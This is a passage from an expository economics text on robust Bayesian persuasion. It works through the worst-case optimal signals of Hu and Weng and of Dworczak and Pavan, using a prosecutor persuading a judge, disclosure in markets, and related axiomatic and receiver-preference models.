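With two states, the set is an interval [α, β], and its endpoints limit how strong the private clue can be. If the prosecutor's prior is 0.3, the interval [0.2, 0.4] means that no clue is more than about 1.6 times as likely under guilt as under innocence, or more than about 1.7 times as likely under innocence as under guilt.

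Hu and Weng also assume that the clue and the message are independent once the state is fixed. A newspaper story written before the trial satisfies this assumption, but a witness whom the judge calls in response to the prosecutor's evidence may not. The sender uses the same signal for every receiver. She might do better by asking the receiver what he believes and offering different signals for different answers. Hu and Weng leave this possibility open.

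The source of the judge's doubt affects how many convictions the prosecutor expects. The signal designed for a judge whose belief in guilt is 0.2 sends "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for one innocent defendant in four. If the judge merely disagrees with her, she uses her own prior and expects to win 0.475 of her cases, as before. If a clue has moved him to 0.2, she would have reached the same belief had she seen it. In such cases, 20 percent of the defendants are guilty, and she expects to win 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of these cases. When a clue moves him up to 0.4, she expects to win 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55.

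### What a signal earns against each private belief

These figures are values of what Hu and Weng call the contingent payoff, the sender's expected payoff from a signal π when the receiver's private belief is p. Let a(p, m) be the action he takes if he held p before reading message m. Then

φ(p) = Σ_ω p(ω) Σₘ π(m | ω) v(a(p, m), ω).

The states carry the weights p and not μ₀, because the private clue is real evidence about the state.

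Once the sender has chosen her signal, Nature chooses a distribution of private beliefs to minimize her payoff, which is the average of φ over that distribution. With two states, φ is a curve above the interval [α, β]. Nature can pick a point on the curve on each side of μ₀, and the sender then gets the height at μ₀ of the straight line between them.

By Hu and Weng's central lemma, the signal's worst-case payoff is C(μ₀), where C is the largest convex function on the admitted set that is nowhere above φ.

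Hu and Weng prove it in two steps. First, φ is never below C, so its average over any distribution of private beliefs is at least the average of C. Because C is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average of C is at least C's value at the average belief, μ₀. Nature therefore cannot push the sender's payoff below C(μ₀). Second, C(μ₀) is by construction the greatest lower bound of the averages of φ over finitely many beliefs that average to μ₀. Nature can choose any of these distributions, so it can bring her payoff arbitrarily close to C(μ₀).

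The signal in the earlier example sends "guilty" for every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in three, and private beliefs lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Its contingent payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.25, jumps to 0.5 at 0.25 and rises to 0.6 at 0.4. The largest convex function below this curve is 0 up to 0.25 and then rises in a straight line to 0.6 at 0.4. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.2, the guarantee already found.

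The set of private beliefs allowed matters as well as the curve. If the judge's private belief could be anything from 0 to 1, the straight line would run from 0 at a belief of 0.25 to 1 at a belief of 1, and the same signal would guarantee only 1/15, about 0.07. Nature would make the judge certain of guilt in one case out of fifteen and keep his belief just below 0.25 in the rest.

The lemma uses a convex envelope where Kamenica and Gentzkow use a concave one, because Nature splits the prior into private beliefs to minimize the average of φ, while their sender splits it into posteriors to maximize the average of v̂.

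The curve v̂ is the same for every signal, so its concave envelope gives the value of the best signal. But each signal has its own φ, and the lemma gives only that signal's guarantee, so the sender still has to search for the signal whose C is highest at the prior. Choosing a distribution of posteriors directly doesn't help, because the same signal produces different posteriors from different private beliefs.

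Private information alone does not cause this difficulty. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who knows how the receiver's clues are distributed can average over them to get a new v̂, then take its concave envelope as usual. Hu and Weng's sender cannot do this because she knows only the range of possible beliefs, not how likely each one is.

### When the receiver may know anything

Suppose first that the sender cannot rule out any private belief the receiver might hold, which Hu and Weng call full ambiguity. Full disclosure is then worst-case optimal. The receiver may already know the state, in which case no signal changes what he does, so no signal can guarantee the sender more than the full-disclosure payoff. Full disclosure gives the sender that payoff whatever the receiver knows.

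In the prosecutor's case, full disclosure guarantees 0.3, since the judge convicts exactly the guilty. The lemma gives the same answer. A judge who is already certain ignores every message, so every signal has φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. A convex function below φ therefore cannot rise above the straight line between these two points, and under full disclosure φ(p) = p, which is that line. The benchmark signal yields 0.6 when the judge has no private information, but it guarantees nothing when he does, because Nature can almost always keep his belief before the message just below 0.3.

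No other signal does as well for this prosecutor. To guarantee 0.3, she needs φ(p) to be at least p at every belief, including that of a judge who is almost sure the defendant is innocent. Such a judge convicts only on evidence close to proof, so the signal must produce conclusive evidence whenever the defendant is guilty.

In other cases, other signals may tie with full disclosure. Suppose a consultant's client hires her only while he is unsure what to do. Full disclosure earns her nothing, because a client who knows the state never hires her. In the worst case every other signal also earns her nothing, so she does no worse by staying silent. Dworczak and Pavan use the sender's best guess about the receiver to choose among tied signals.

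Hu and Weng also show that full disclosure strictly beats silence at every prior that rules out no state, provided there is at least one belief at which the sender would rather reveal the state than let the receiver act on that belief. If there is no such belief, she never gains.

One belief, q, is enough because any prior that gives every state positive probability is a mixture of q and some beliefs that put probability one on a single state. Nature can therefore give the receiver a clue that sometimes leaves him with belief q and otherwise reveals the state. The sender earns the same from silence as from disclosure when the receiver knows the state, but less from silence when the receiver's belief is q.

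A sender may therefore gain from disclosure under full ambiguity even when she would gain nothing without it. Suppose the prosecutor's prior probability of guilt is 0.7. If the judge has no private information, he convicts everyone without hearing any evidence, so she should say nothing. If he may know anything, silence guarantees a conviction probability of only 0.4, because a clue might put his belief in guilt just below 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and make him certain of guilt in the rest. Full disclosure guarantees 0.7, which is better than silence but still worse than the certain conviction she gets when he has no private information.

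### When the receiver knows only a little

Under full ambiguity, the sender allows for a receiver who knows everything, which is often far-fetched. Hu and Weng also study the other extreme, local ambiguity, where she considers only private beliefs close to the prior. They prove that, under a condition on the receiver's payoffs, her best guarantee approaches what she could earn if he had no private information as those beliefs get closer to the prior. So if she strictly gains from persuasion when he has no private information, she still gains when he has a little. Gradwohl and colleagues study the same kind of continuity when the sender is slightly unsure of the receiver's preferences.

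If the receiver has a little private information, the sender can still guarantee nearly the same payoff, but usually only with a different signal. The benchmark signal failed with the judge whose prior was 0.29, so it guarantees 0 if private beliefs may lie anywhere from 0.29 to 0.31. A signal that sends "guilty" for a share 29/71 (about 0.41) of innocent defendants convinces every judge in that interval and guarantees 0.586.

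In the general proof, Hu and Weng make the same repair by moving each posterior that the optimal signal produces slightly into the region where the receiver strictly prefers the action the sender wants. The new posteriors may no longer average to the prior, so Hu and Weng add a message, sent very rarely, that brings the average back to the prior. A receiver whose private belief is near the prior then takes the intended action after every message except the rare one, so the sender loses little.

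This works only if each of these regions has a nonempty interior, so Hu and Weng assume that every action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is uniquely optimal at some belief.

The counterexample has two states and three actions. In the judge version, he acquits if his belief that the defendant is guilty is below 0.5 and convicts if it is above. At exactly 0.5, he is also willing to order a retrial. The sender gets 1 from a retrial and 0 from either verdict. If the prior is 0.3 and the judge has no private information, she can bring his belief to exactly 0.5 in 60 percent of cases. He does what she prefers when he is indifferent, so her expected payoff is 0.6.

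If the judge's private belief can vary at all, the sender's guarantee falls to 0. A message that moves a judge from 0.3 to 0.5 moves one who starts at 0.301 to slightly above 0.5, and he convicts. Each private belief therefore needs a message of exactly the right strength, but a signal can send at most countably many messages with positive probability. So nature can always find one belief just below the prior and another just above it for which the sender has no such message.

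Almost any change in the judge's payoffs removes this problem. If he likes retrials slightly more, he orders them over a range of posteriors, and if he likes them slightly less, he never orders one. But the theorem gives no bound on how close the private beliefs must be to the prior. If the judge orders a retrial at posteriors between 0.49 and 0.51, for example, the message aimed at 0.5 works only for private beliefs between about 0.292 and 0.308, so a prosecutor who relies on it needs to know the judge's belief almost exactly.

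The original prosecutor can tolerate much more uncertainty. When private beliefs may differ from the prior by 0.01 in either direction, she can guarantee a conviction probability of 0.586, as above. This falls to 0.533 at 0.05 and 0.475 at 0.1. She loses a little over one conviction per hundred cases for each percentage point by which the judge's belief may vary.

### The solution with two states and two actions

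Hu and Weng solve the prosecutor's problem for any interval [α, β] between the two extremes. If α is at least 0.5, the judge convicts whatever his clue is, so the prosecutor should say nothing. Now suppose α is below 0.5.

It helps to label each message by the lowest private belief at which it secures a conviction. For message m this is

s = π(m | innocent) / (π(m | innocent) + π(m | guilty)).

Conclusive proof of guilt is labeled 0 and proof of innocence is labeled 1. A judge with private belief p convicts after every message whose label is at most p, and φ(p) is the probability that he receives such a message.

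The guarantee C(μ₀) is the greatest height at the prior of any straight line that stays below φ over the whole interval. To keep φ above a given line, the prosecutor needs enough messages with low labels at every point along it. Their supply is limited because the message probabilities must sum to one in each state. Hu and Weng show that she makes the best use of this supply when φ follows the line exactly instead of jumping above it in places. Setting φ equal to a given line gives a differential equation for the distribution of labels. If the line is too steep, the solution requires more strong messages than she has.

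The prosecutor can therefore restrict herself to signals for which φ(p) = max{0, ℓ(p)}, where ℓ is an increasing straight line. This curve is already convex, so C equals φ, and Nature gains nothing by giving the judge private information. The best line depends on where the prior lies in the interval.

For low priors, the best rule is the one she would use if the judge were known to be at α. She sends "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a share α/(1 − α) of the innocent ones. Every judge in the interval convicts after that message, so

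φ(p) = p + (1 − p) α/(1 − α),

which is a straight line over the whole interval. With private beliefs in [0.2, 0.4] and a prior of 0.3, it guarantees 0.475.

No signal guarantees the prosecutor a probability of conviction above 0.475. Suppose a clue puts the judge's probability of guilt at 0.2 half the time and at 0.4 half the time, and the prosecutor knows these odds. Let g be the probability that a guilty defendant produces a given message. If the message convinces the judge at 0.2, innocent defendants can produce it with probability at most g/4, and it adds at most 0.3g + 0.7g/4 = 0.475g to the probability of conviction. If it convinces the judge only at 0.4, innocent defendants can produce it with probability at most 2g/3, and it adds at most half of 0.4g + 0.6 × 2g/3, which is 0.4g. The values of g sum to one over all messages, so the probability of conviction cannot exceed 0.475.

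For this interval and prior, the answer is the same as when Nature chooses the judge's prior. Requiring private beliefs to average to 0.3 does not help the prosecutor, because the judge's belief can still be 0.2 half the time.

It helps the prosecutor when the prior is close to the top of the interval. If the prior is 0.38, a clue can put the judge at 0.2 in at most one case out of ten, since he has to be at 0.4 in the other nine. The rule designed for 0.2 now guarantees a conviction probability of 0.38 + 0.62/4 = 0.535, but she gives up convictions in all ten cases to persuade a judge at 0.2, whom she meets in at most one.

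Hu and Weng find the prior at which she should stop doing this. For any belief x, let

r(x) = √( x(1 − β) / ((1 − x)β) ).

The rule designed for α is optimal up to the cutoff

μ* = (2 − r(α)) / (2 + r(α)(1 − 2α)/α).

For the interval [0.2, 0.4], r(0.2) is about 0.612 and the cutoff is about 0.362, so the prior of 0.3 is below the cutoff and 0.38 is above it. If β is 1, the rule designed for α is optimal at every prior, because a judge who is sure of guilt always convicts and no signal can improve on that.

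Above the cutoff, when β is at most 0.5, the prosecutor gives up on judges below some belief x and earns more from the rest. Her contingent payoff is 0 up to x and a rising straight line from there to β, and her guarantee is

(μ₀ − x) / ((1 − x)(1 − r(x))),

with x chosen to make this as large as possible. (Hu and Weng's own formula gives half this number, because they divide all payoffs by the number of states.) At a prior of 0.38 the best x is about 0.255 and the guarantee is about 0.592, nearly six more convictions per hundred cases than the cautious rule guarantees. A judge at 0.2 now never convicts, where before he convicted 40 percent of the time, but a judge at 0.4 convicts 69 percent of the time instead of 55. At a prior of 0.3 the same approach would be a mistake, since no choice of x in the interval guarantees more than about 0.32.

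If Nature chose the judge's prior from the same interval, it would always choose 0.2, and a prosecutor with a prior of 0.38 could guarantee a conviction probability of only 0.535. Knowing that the judge's doubts come from evidence rather than a different prior therefore raises her guarantee by nearly six percentage points, but it would not raise it at all if her prior were 0.3.

The rule for high priors uses a continuous range of messages, whereas the cautious rule uses two. Every guilty defendant and just under half of the innocent ones produce an incriminating message, but the messages vary in strength. The strongest would convince a judge with a prior as low as 0.255, and the weakest only a judge with a prior of at least 0.4. In practice, the prosecutor might report a forensic match as a score instead of a yes or no.

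Grading the messages protects her from Nature, because a slightly more sceptical judge convicts only slightly less often and φ has no jump to exploit. If she instead sent a single "guilty" message aimed at a judge whose belief is 0.25, φ would jump at 0.25, Nature would often place the judge just below that, and the guarantee would be 0.52. No single message aimed at a belief above 0.2 guarantees more than about 0.53, which is less than the cautious rule guarantees.

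When β is above 0.5 and α is at least 1 − β, the rule for high priors leads a judge at β to convict with certainty and a judge at α to convict some of the time. Suppose private beliefs lie in [0.4, 0.7] and the prior is 0.68. The prior exceeds the cutoff of about 0.646, so this rule applies. A judge at 0.7 always convicts, a judge at 0.4 convicts about 34 percent of the time, and the guarantee is about 0.956. Without a private clue, the judge would convict everyone even if the prosecutor said nothing. But silence guarantees only 0.9 here, because a clue could lower his belief to just below 0.5 in one case out of ten. The rule designed for a judge at 0.4 guarantees slightly less than silence, about 0.893.

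## Worst case first, best guess second

A sender who ranks signals only by their guarantees may have no way to choose between them. The consultant in the previous section has this problem, because every signal guarantees her nothing. If she is fairly confident that her client has no other source of information, she should stay silent and get hired, but the maxmin rule ranks silence no higher than any other signal.

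The sender first discards every signal that is not worst-case optimal. She then chooses the remaining signal that gives her the highest payoff under her conjecture, which is her best guess about what else the receiver will learn and how he will break ties. Dworczak and Pavan call this choice a robust solution. Their basic model uses the standard conjecture that the receiver learns only what she tells him and does what she prefers when he is indifferent. Under this conjecture, the consultant's robust solution is to say nothing.

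Their worst case is harsher than Hu and Weng's. Nature sees the sender's message before deciding what else the receiver learns, as when a judge hears the prosecutor's evidence and then calls a witness. This extra information may depend on both the message and the state. An indifferent receiver does whatever is worst for the sender. Full disclosure is still worst-case optimal, for the same reason as in Hu and Weng's model.

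### A judge who also passes sentence

In Dworczak and Pavan's main example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if he believes the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. He then sets a sentence based on the probability of a felony given guilt. Suppose the sentence is 2 years if he is sure the crime was a misdemeanour, rises linearly to 10 years when the two crimes are equally likely, and stays at 10 when a felony is more likely. The prosecutor wants to maximise the average sentence, counting an acquittal as zero.

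In her Bayesian solution, she sends "innocent" for half of the innocent defendants and "guilty" for everyone else. After "guilty", the three states are equally likely, so the judge's probability of guilt is exactly 2/3 and he gives 10 years. This happens three times in four, so she expects 7.5 years, or 3/4 of the maximum.

Now suppose a witness identifies a small share of the felons and otherwise keeps quiet. When the witness says nothing, the probability the judge assigns to guilt falls slightly, to below 2/3, so he acquits. Almost everyone goes free, so the guarantee is 0. Full disclosure would have given the prosecutor 2 years for each misdemeanour and 10 for each felony, an average of 3.

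Leaving a margin protected her in the earlier models, but it isn't enough here. Suppose she labels so few innocent defendants "guilty" that the label leaves the judge 90 percent sure, so nine out of ten defendants with that label are guilty. If a witness identifies slightly more than seven of the nine, the judge is left with one innocent defendant and slightly fewer than two guilty ones, and he acquits everyone who remains. Under full disclosure, he would have convicted all nine.

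She does better by always revealing innocence and never revealing which crime a guilty defendant committed. The judge then gives every guilty defendant the maximum of 10 years, so the expected sentence is 5 years. A witness hurts her most by revealing the crime, which lowers the expected sentence to 3 years. Partial hints hurt her less because the sentence is a concave function of the probability of a felony. Her signal has the same guarantee as full disclosure and gives an expected sentence 2 years longer under the conjecture, and it is her robust solution.

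Under the Bayesian solution, a hostile witness can harm the prosecutor more by revealing a little than by revealing everything. A witness who reveals everything leaves her with 3 years, while one who identifies only a few felons leaves her with almost nothing. So the fact that a witness could reveal everything anyway does not justify using the Bayesian solution.

### Which states a message may leave open

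The general result needs two functions. Let w(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on belief μ and breaks ties against her. Let L(μ) be what she would expect if he started at μ and then learned the state:

L(μ) = Σ_ω μ(ω) w(ω),

where w(ω) is her payoff when he is certain of ω. Call a set of states admissible if w(μ) ≥ L(μ) for every belief μ that rules out all states outside the set. On such a set, she never does worse by leaving the receiver unsure than by telling him the truth.

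By Dworczak and Pavan's separation theorem, a signal is worst-case optimal if and only if, after every message, the states that the receiver still considers possible form an admissible set. Among these signals, the robust solutions are those that give the sender the highest expected payoff under the conjecture.

The proof of the first part uses the linearity of L. Whatever signal the sender uses, the average of L over her messages is L(μ₀), the full-disclosure payoff. After each message, Nature can limit her payoff to L(μ) by revealing the state. Her guarantee therefore equals L(μ₀) only if Nature cannot push her payoff below L(μ) after any message.

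Suppose a message leaves belief μ, and some belief η over the states still possible has w(η) < L(η). Since μ gives each of those states some probability, it is a mixture of η, with a small weight ε, and some other belief η′. Nature can produce η with probability ε and reveal the state the rest of the time. The sender then gets

ε w(η) + (1 − ε) L(η′) < ε L(η) + (1 − ε) L(η′) = L(μ),

so the signal is not worst-case optimal. If there is no such η, every belief Nature could produce pays at least as much as disclosure. The average of w is then at least the average of L, which is L(μ), and Nature can do no better than reveal the state.

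Yang and Yang (2026) reach the same theorem geometrically in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*. After a message, the sender's worst-case payoff is the largest convex function below w, evaluated at the receiver's belief. This function never exceeds L, which is linear. If a convex function never exceeds a linear one and equals it at a belief that gives every state in a set positive probability, the two are equal at every belief over that set. The worst-case payoff can therefore equal L at such a belief only if w ≥ L at every belief over the set.

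The worst case depends on which states a message leaves possible, however unlikely they are. This is why adding a margin did not help the prosecutor. If "guilty" leaves any chance of innocence, Nature can sometimes make the judge nearly certain of innocence. He then acquits, and w is 0 while L is still positive. Innocence therefore cannot share a message with either crime. The two crimes can share a message because w is concave between them.

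The theorem also makes robust solutions easier to compute. The sender can replace her conjectured payoff with a very low number at every belief that leaves an inadmissible set of states possible, then take the concave envelope as usual. She never needs more messages than there are states.

### With two states, all or nothing

When there are only two states and the pair is admissible, every signal is worst-case optimal, so the robust solutions are the Bayesian solutions. If instead w falls below L at even one belief, full disclosure is the only robust solution.

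The original prosecutor, who faces only two states, guilt and innocence, therefore has to disclose everything, as she did under full ambiguity. Only full disclosure passes the first test, so her conjecture does not affect her choice. At a prior of 0.3, she wins 30 percent of her cases, half as many as she would win with the benchmark signal if her conjecture were true.

This is a large loss compared with the 0.475 she could guarantee when the judge's belief lay between 0.2 and 0.4. It arises because Nature in Dworczak and Pavan's model can give the judge any evidence, including evidence tailored to the prosecutor's message. A prosecutor who can rule out most of that evidence would do better with a model that excludes it.

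### Does the sender reveal more?

In the three-state example, the robust solution is more informative than the Bayesian one. In general, Dworczak and Pavan prove only that for every Bayesian solution, there is a robust solution that is either more informative or not comparable with it.

The proof relies on the fact that every subset of an admissible set is admissible. A more informative signal can only shrink the set of states the receiver considers possible, so any signal more informative than a worst-case optimal one is itself worst-case optimal. Suppose a Bayesian solution is more informative than some robust solution. It then passes the first test, and since no signal earns more under the conjecture, it is a robust solution too. A Bayesian solution can therefore never be strictly more informative than every robust solution. (This relies on Nature seeing the message before it moves.)

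The two solutions may not be comparable because a sender who has to separate some states may pool others instead. For example, her Bayesian solution might pool states 1 and 2 and reveal state 3. If the pair 1 and 2 is inadmissible, she may reveal state 1 and pool 2 with 3, which leaves a receiver who needs to tell 2 from 3 worse off.

### Three markets

Dworczak and Pavan apply the theorem to a seller whose good is worth ω to her and ω + D to the buyer. She chooses a disclosure rule before she learns ω. The price is then drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, and they trade if both accept it. The buyer faces adverse selection, since a seller who accepts a low price may have a low-value good.

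Let D be 0.2. If the buyer knows ω, he and the seller trade at any price between ω and ω + 0.2, which gives the seller an average gain of D²/2 = 0.02. Suppose instead that a message leaves both 0.2 and 0.6 possible, and further news convinces the buyer that 0.6 is less likely. He never pays more than 0.6, so the better good goes unsold. The worse good sells for no more than it would if he knew its value, because at any price below 0.6 he knows that only the worse good is on offer. The seller's average gain falls below 0.02, so she must separate the two values. The same argument applies to any two values more than D apart.

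Values within D of each other form an admissible set. Rearranging Dworczak and Pavan's payoff formula for this case shows that the seller's average gain is D²/2 plus half the variance of the values still possible after her message, as long as the buyer's highest acceptable price is below 1. Variance is never negative, so pooling never gives her less than disclosure, and she therefore pools as much as she can. In any robust solution, any two messages together cover a range wider than D, since otherwise she would gain by merging them.

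For example, suppose the values 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 are equally likely. She can pool the middle value with either neighbour but cannot pool all three. Pooling 0.2 with 0.35 and revealing 0.5 gives her about 0.0219. She does better by pooling half of the middle goods with the low ones and half with the high ones. This is the robust solution, and it gives her 0.0225.

A Bayesian seller would go further. When two values are more than D apart, her best signal is to hide some of the bad goods among the good ones, where they sell at high prices. Her gain then depends on the buyer learning nothing more.

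The second market comes from *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019). A seller wants a buyer to accept a good at a fixed price. The buyer has private information about the good's quality, and the seller knows the distribution of that information. Guo and Shmaya show that each type of buyer should accept an interval of qualities, and that a more optimistic type's interval should contain a less optimistic type's. If the price is 5, an optimistic buyer might accept any quality of 3 or more, and a pessimistic buyer any quality of 4 or more.

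Dworczak and Pavan treat the distribution of the buyer's private information as a conjecture that may be wrong. A message is then inadmissible if it is consistent with both a quality above the price and one at or below it, because the buyer could receive bad news and refuse a good he would want if he knew its quality. The seller therefore has to tell him whether the good is worth more than the price. His private information then doesn't affect whether he buys, so the intervals disappear and the seller no longer needs her conjecture about it.

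Robustness requires no sacrifice in the third market, a model of price discrimination by Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris. A monopolist sets a price for a buyer whose value it does not know, and a third party decides what the monopolist learns about that value. If the third party wants to help the buyer, every signal is worst-case optimal. A monopolist who knows the buyer's value charges exactly that, so full disclosure leaves the buyer with zero surplus, the least he can get.

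Suppose six buyers in ten value the good at 2 and the rest value it at 1. An uninformed monopolist charges 2, and no buyer gains anything. If the third party identifies a third of the high-value buyers, the remaining group is evenly split, so the monopolist is indifferent between the two prices and charges that group 1. Four buyers in ten then gain 1 each. This signal is the Bayesian solution. It is also a robust solution, but only in the sense that no other signal guarantees more, and its guarantee is 0.

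If the third party instead wants to raise the monopolist's profit, she must separate every pair of values. With values 1 and 2 equally likely, an uninformed monopolist earns 1 on average at either price, while one who knows the value earns 1.5 on average. Full disclosure is again the only robust solution, but she would choose it even if she ignored the worst case.

### Learning something irrelevant on purpose

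In *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) apply the separation theorem to a voter who wants to influence her own later choice. A candidate's policy is good or bad, and there may be a scandal about him. All four combinations are equally likely. Today the voter cares only about the policy, so her payoff from approving the candidate is 1 if his policy is good and −1 if it is bad. On election day, that payoff will be 2 higher if there is no scandal and 2 lower if there is one. She can choose some of the news she sees, but other news may also reach her.

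The obvious plan is to read about the policy and block all news of scandals. If nothing else reaches her, she approves exactly the good candidates and earns 1/2. But after learning that the policy is good, she approves only if she thinks the chance of no scandal is above 1/4. Hostile news can keep her estimate at 1/4 two-thirds of the time, so she approves only a third of the good candidates. Similarly, hostile news can lead her to approve two-thirds of the bad ones. The plan therefore guarantees only 1/2 × 1/3 − 1/2 × 2/3 = −1/6.

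If she instead reads only about scandals, she approves every candidate without one and rejects every candidate with one, and no further news can change her decisions. Half of those she approves are good, so she earns 0 whatever happens. Full disclosure also earns her 0, so learning only the irrelevant fact is worst-case optimal. In general, Kitano and Yanagita show that if the later self weighs a scandal more heavily than a good policy, worst-case optimality requires separating good candidates with a scandal from good candidates without one. A corresponding condition applies to bad candidates.

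Kitano and Yanagita stop at worst-case optimality, but adding Dworczak and Pavan's second step would change the voter's choice. Suppose she learns only whether both facts favour the candidate, neither does, or exactly one does. Her guaranteed payoff is still 0, but under the conjecture that no other news reaches her, she now earns 1/4 on average. She approves candidates with a good policy and no scandal, and those with exactly one favourable fact give her an average of 0 whether or not she approves them. No other worst-case optimal signal earns her more under this conjecture.

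### How much weight on the worst case?

A robust solution puts the guarantee strictly first. The prosecutor in the two-state case would give up any number of expected convictions for the smallest improvement in her guarantee, which seems extreme. Dworczak and Pavan therefore consider a sender who maximizes a weighted sum, with weight λ on her worst-case payoff and 1 − λ on her expected payoff under the conjecture.

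They prove that, under a regularity condition, this sender chooses exactly the robust solutions whenever the weight λ is above some threshold below 1. The threshold is below 1 because worst-case optimality restricts only which states a message leaves possible. If the sender produces an inadmissible belief, her loss in the worst case is at least some constant δ times the distance to the nearest admissible belief. Her gain under the conjecture is at most another constant Δ times the same distance. The loss outweighs the gain when λδ > (1 − λ)Δ, or equivalently when λ > Δ/(Δ + δ).

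In the two-state prosecutor's case, the benchmark signal earns 0.6 under the conjecture and 0 in the worst case, so its weighted value is 0.6(1 − λ). Full disclosure always earns 0.3. The prosecutor therefore discloses everything if λ is above 1/2 and uses the benchmark signal if it is below. No signal in between beats both.

The weights can also represent the beliefs of a Bayesian who thinks Nature is hostile with probability λ and otherwise behaves as conjectured. Under this interpretation, the prosecutor discloses everything only if she thinks the witness is more likely than not to be perfectly hostile. If she puts the chance at one in ten, the benchmark signal earns her 0.54 on average. The theorem shows that the robust solution is less extreme than it first appears, but not that a moderately worried sender should adopt it.

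The regularity condition rules out conjectured payoffs that fall infinitely steeply as the probability of some states shrinks to zero. *Supplement to "Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best"* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) gives an example that violates it. Leaving two states possible with probability x each raises the sender's payoff by √x under the conjecture and lowers her worst-case payoff by 3x. For small x, √x is far larger than 3x, so she leaves both states possible with a small probability whenever the weight λ on the worst case is below 1. As λ approaches 1, her choices still approach a robust solution, but they never approach some other robust solutions.

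### Avoiding dominated signals

Even a sender who has little faith in her conjecture may want to use it, because worst-case optimality alone does not rule out dominated signals. One signal dominates another if it does at least as well however Nature responds, and strictly better for some response. In the three-state example, full disclosure is worst-case optimal, but a signal that reveals innocence and pools the two crimes never does worse and often does better.

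Dworczak and Pavan prove that at least one robust solution is undominated. A signal that dominated a robust solution would do at least as well both in the worst case and under the conjecture, so it would also be a robust solution. Most of the proof shows that not every robust solution can be dominated by another.

If the conjecture is favourable enough to the sender, every robust solution is undominated. The standard conjecture, that the receiver learns only from the sender's signal and breaks ties in her favour, meets this condition, but a pessimistic one may not. For example, if the prosecutor expects the witness to reveal everything, every signal gives her the same payoff under her conjecture, so full disclosure counts as a robust solution even though it is dominated.

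Bayesian solutions can be dominated even under the standard conjecture. In an example from the supplement, there are two equally likely states and the sender's payoff is (|μ − 1/2| − 1/4)², where μ is the receiver's belief in one of them. The payoff is 1/16 when the receiver is certain of the state or thinks the states equally likely, and 0 when μ is 1/4 or 3/4. Silence and full disclosure both earn 1/16 under the conjecture, so a sender who considers only her conjecture has no reason to avoid silence. But full disclosure earns 1/16 whatever Nature does, while silence earns nothing if Nature moves the receiver's belief to 1/4 or 3/4. A sender who also considers the worst case therefore chooses full disclosure over silence.

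### Axioms for a sender who fears leaks

Kitano and Yanagita's axiomatic model gives a foundation for the worst-case half of this approach. As described earlier, their sender ranks pairs of a signal σ and a menu of actions, and values each pair by the worst leak she fears.

Three of the six axioms do not concern robustness. One is that the sender's ranking is complete, transitive and suitably continuous. Another is that she ranks actions by expected utility when she sends no information and the receiver has only one action available, which determines her prior and her utility function. The third is that a lottery whose odds do not depend on the state is worth the same to her whatever signal comes with it.

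The axiom called sender pessimism applies to ties, when several plans are optimal for the receiver. The sender is then at least as happy to commit him to any one of these plans as to let him choose. Letting him choose is also exactly as good for her as one of the plans, so she must expect him to choose the one she likes least.

The other two axioms concern leaks. Betweenness requires the value of a menu paired with σ to lie between the values the menu would have under two signals, each at least as informative as σ. This rules out a sender who expects something worse than any leak could cause. Menu-independent leakage makes her fears consistent across menus. If she values σ with one menu as though leaks had turned it into σ*, she cannot value σ with another menu more highly than she would value σ* with that menu.

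The fear of ties and the fear of leaks are separate. If Kitano and Yanagita reverse the axiom about ties, they get a sender who still fears leaks but expects the receiver to break ties in her favour. If they also replace the two axioms about leaks with the assumption that every signal arrives as sent, they get the standard model of persuasion.

An observer who knew all of a sender's choices could work out her prior and how much she fears leaks, because the choices are consistent with only one prior and one largest set of leaks. If sender A's largest sets always contain sender B's, A values every signal less than B does, relative to a sure prize, and A says nothing whenever B does.

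This last result depends on the assumption that no information leaks when the sender is silent, which Dworczak and Pavan do not make. The earlier prosecutor with a prior of 0.7 can stay silent and win every case in Kitano and Yanagita's model, but silence guarantees her only 0.4 in Dworczak and Pavan's, where a witness may come forward anyway. The axioms leave out the conjecture, so they do not justify using it to choose among tied signals.

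They do let the sender fear some leaks and not others. In one special case, she worries only about a fact-checker who reveals the whole state with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. Suppose the prosecutor with a prior of 0.3 thinks this probability could be anything up to 1/2. The benchmark signal, with slightly fewer false "guilty" messages so that the judge is not indifferent, then guarantees a conviction probability of just under 0.45, against 0.3 for full disclosure. A fact-checker of this kind can never push the conviction probability below 0.3, because he reveals either everything or nothing. It can fall to 0 only if a witness reveals a small amount of carefully chosen information.

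## When the receiver's preferences are unknown, and regret as a rival criterion

Two judges who agree about the evidence can still reach different verdicts, because one demands more proof than the other. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, by Eitan Sapiro-Gheiler, models a sender who doesn't know how much proof the receiver demands. Every receiver shares her prior and updates as she expects, but each has a private cutoff r between 0 and 1 and acts only if his posterior expectation of the state is above r. The sender knows only the range of the cutoffs and their average, r*. In the paper's example, a politician knows how cost-effective the average voter wants a welfare programme to be, but not how much voters differ.

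### The higher number wins

With two states, the posterior expectation is the probability of guilt. A judge's cutoff does not affect how he updates, so the prosecutor can again choose a distribution of posteriors directly, which she could not do when the judge had private information. Nature chooses a distribution of cutoffs with average r*. The judge convicts if the posterior drawn from the prosecutor's distribution exceeds the cutoff drawn independently from Nature's. Economists had already used games of this kind to model campaign spending and all-pay auctions.

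Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the average cutoff is 0.5. The benchmark signal produces a posterior of 0.5 in 60 percent of cases. Nature can give every judge a cutoff of exactly 0.5, and since ties go against the sender here, nobody convicts. Raising the posterior above 0.5 helps only a little. If the "guilty" message produces a posterior of x, Nature gives a share 0.5/x of the judges a cutoff of x and the rest a cutoff of 0, so the guaranteed probability of conviction is (0.3/x)(1 − 0.5/x). Its maximum is only 0.15, reached at x = 1, which is full disclosure.

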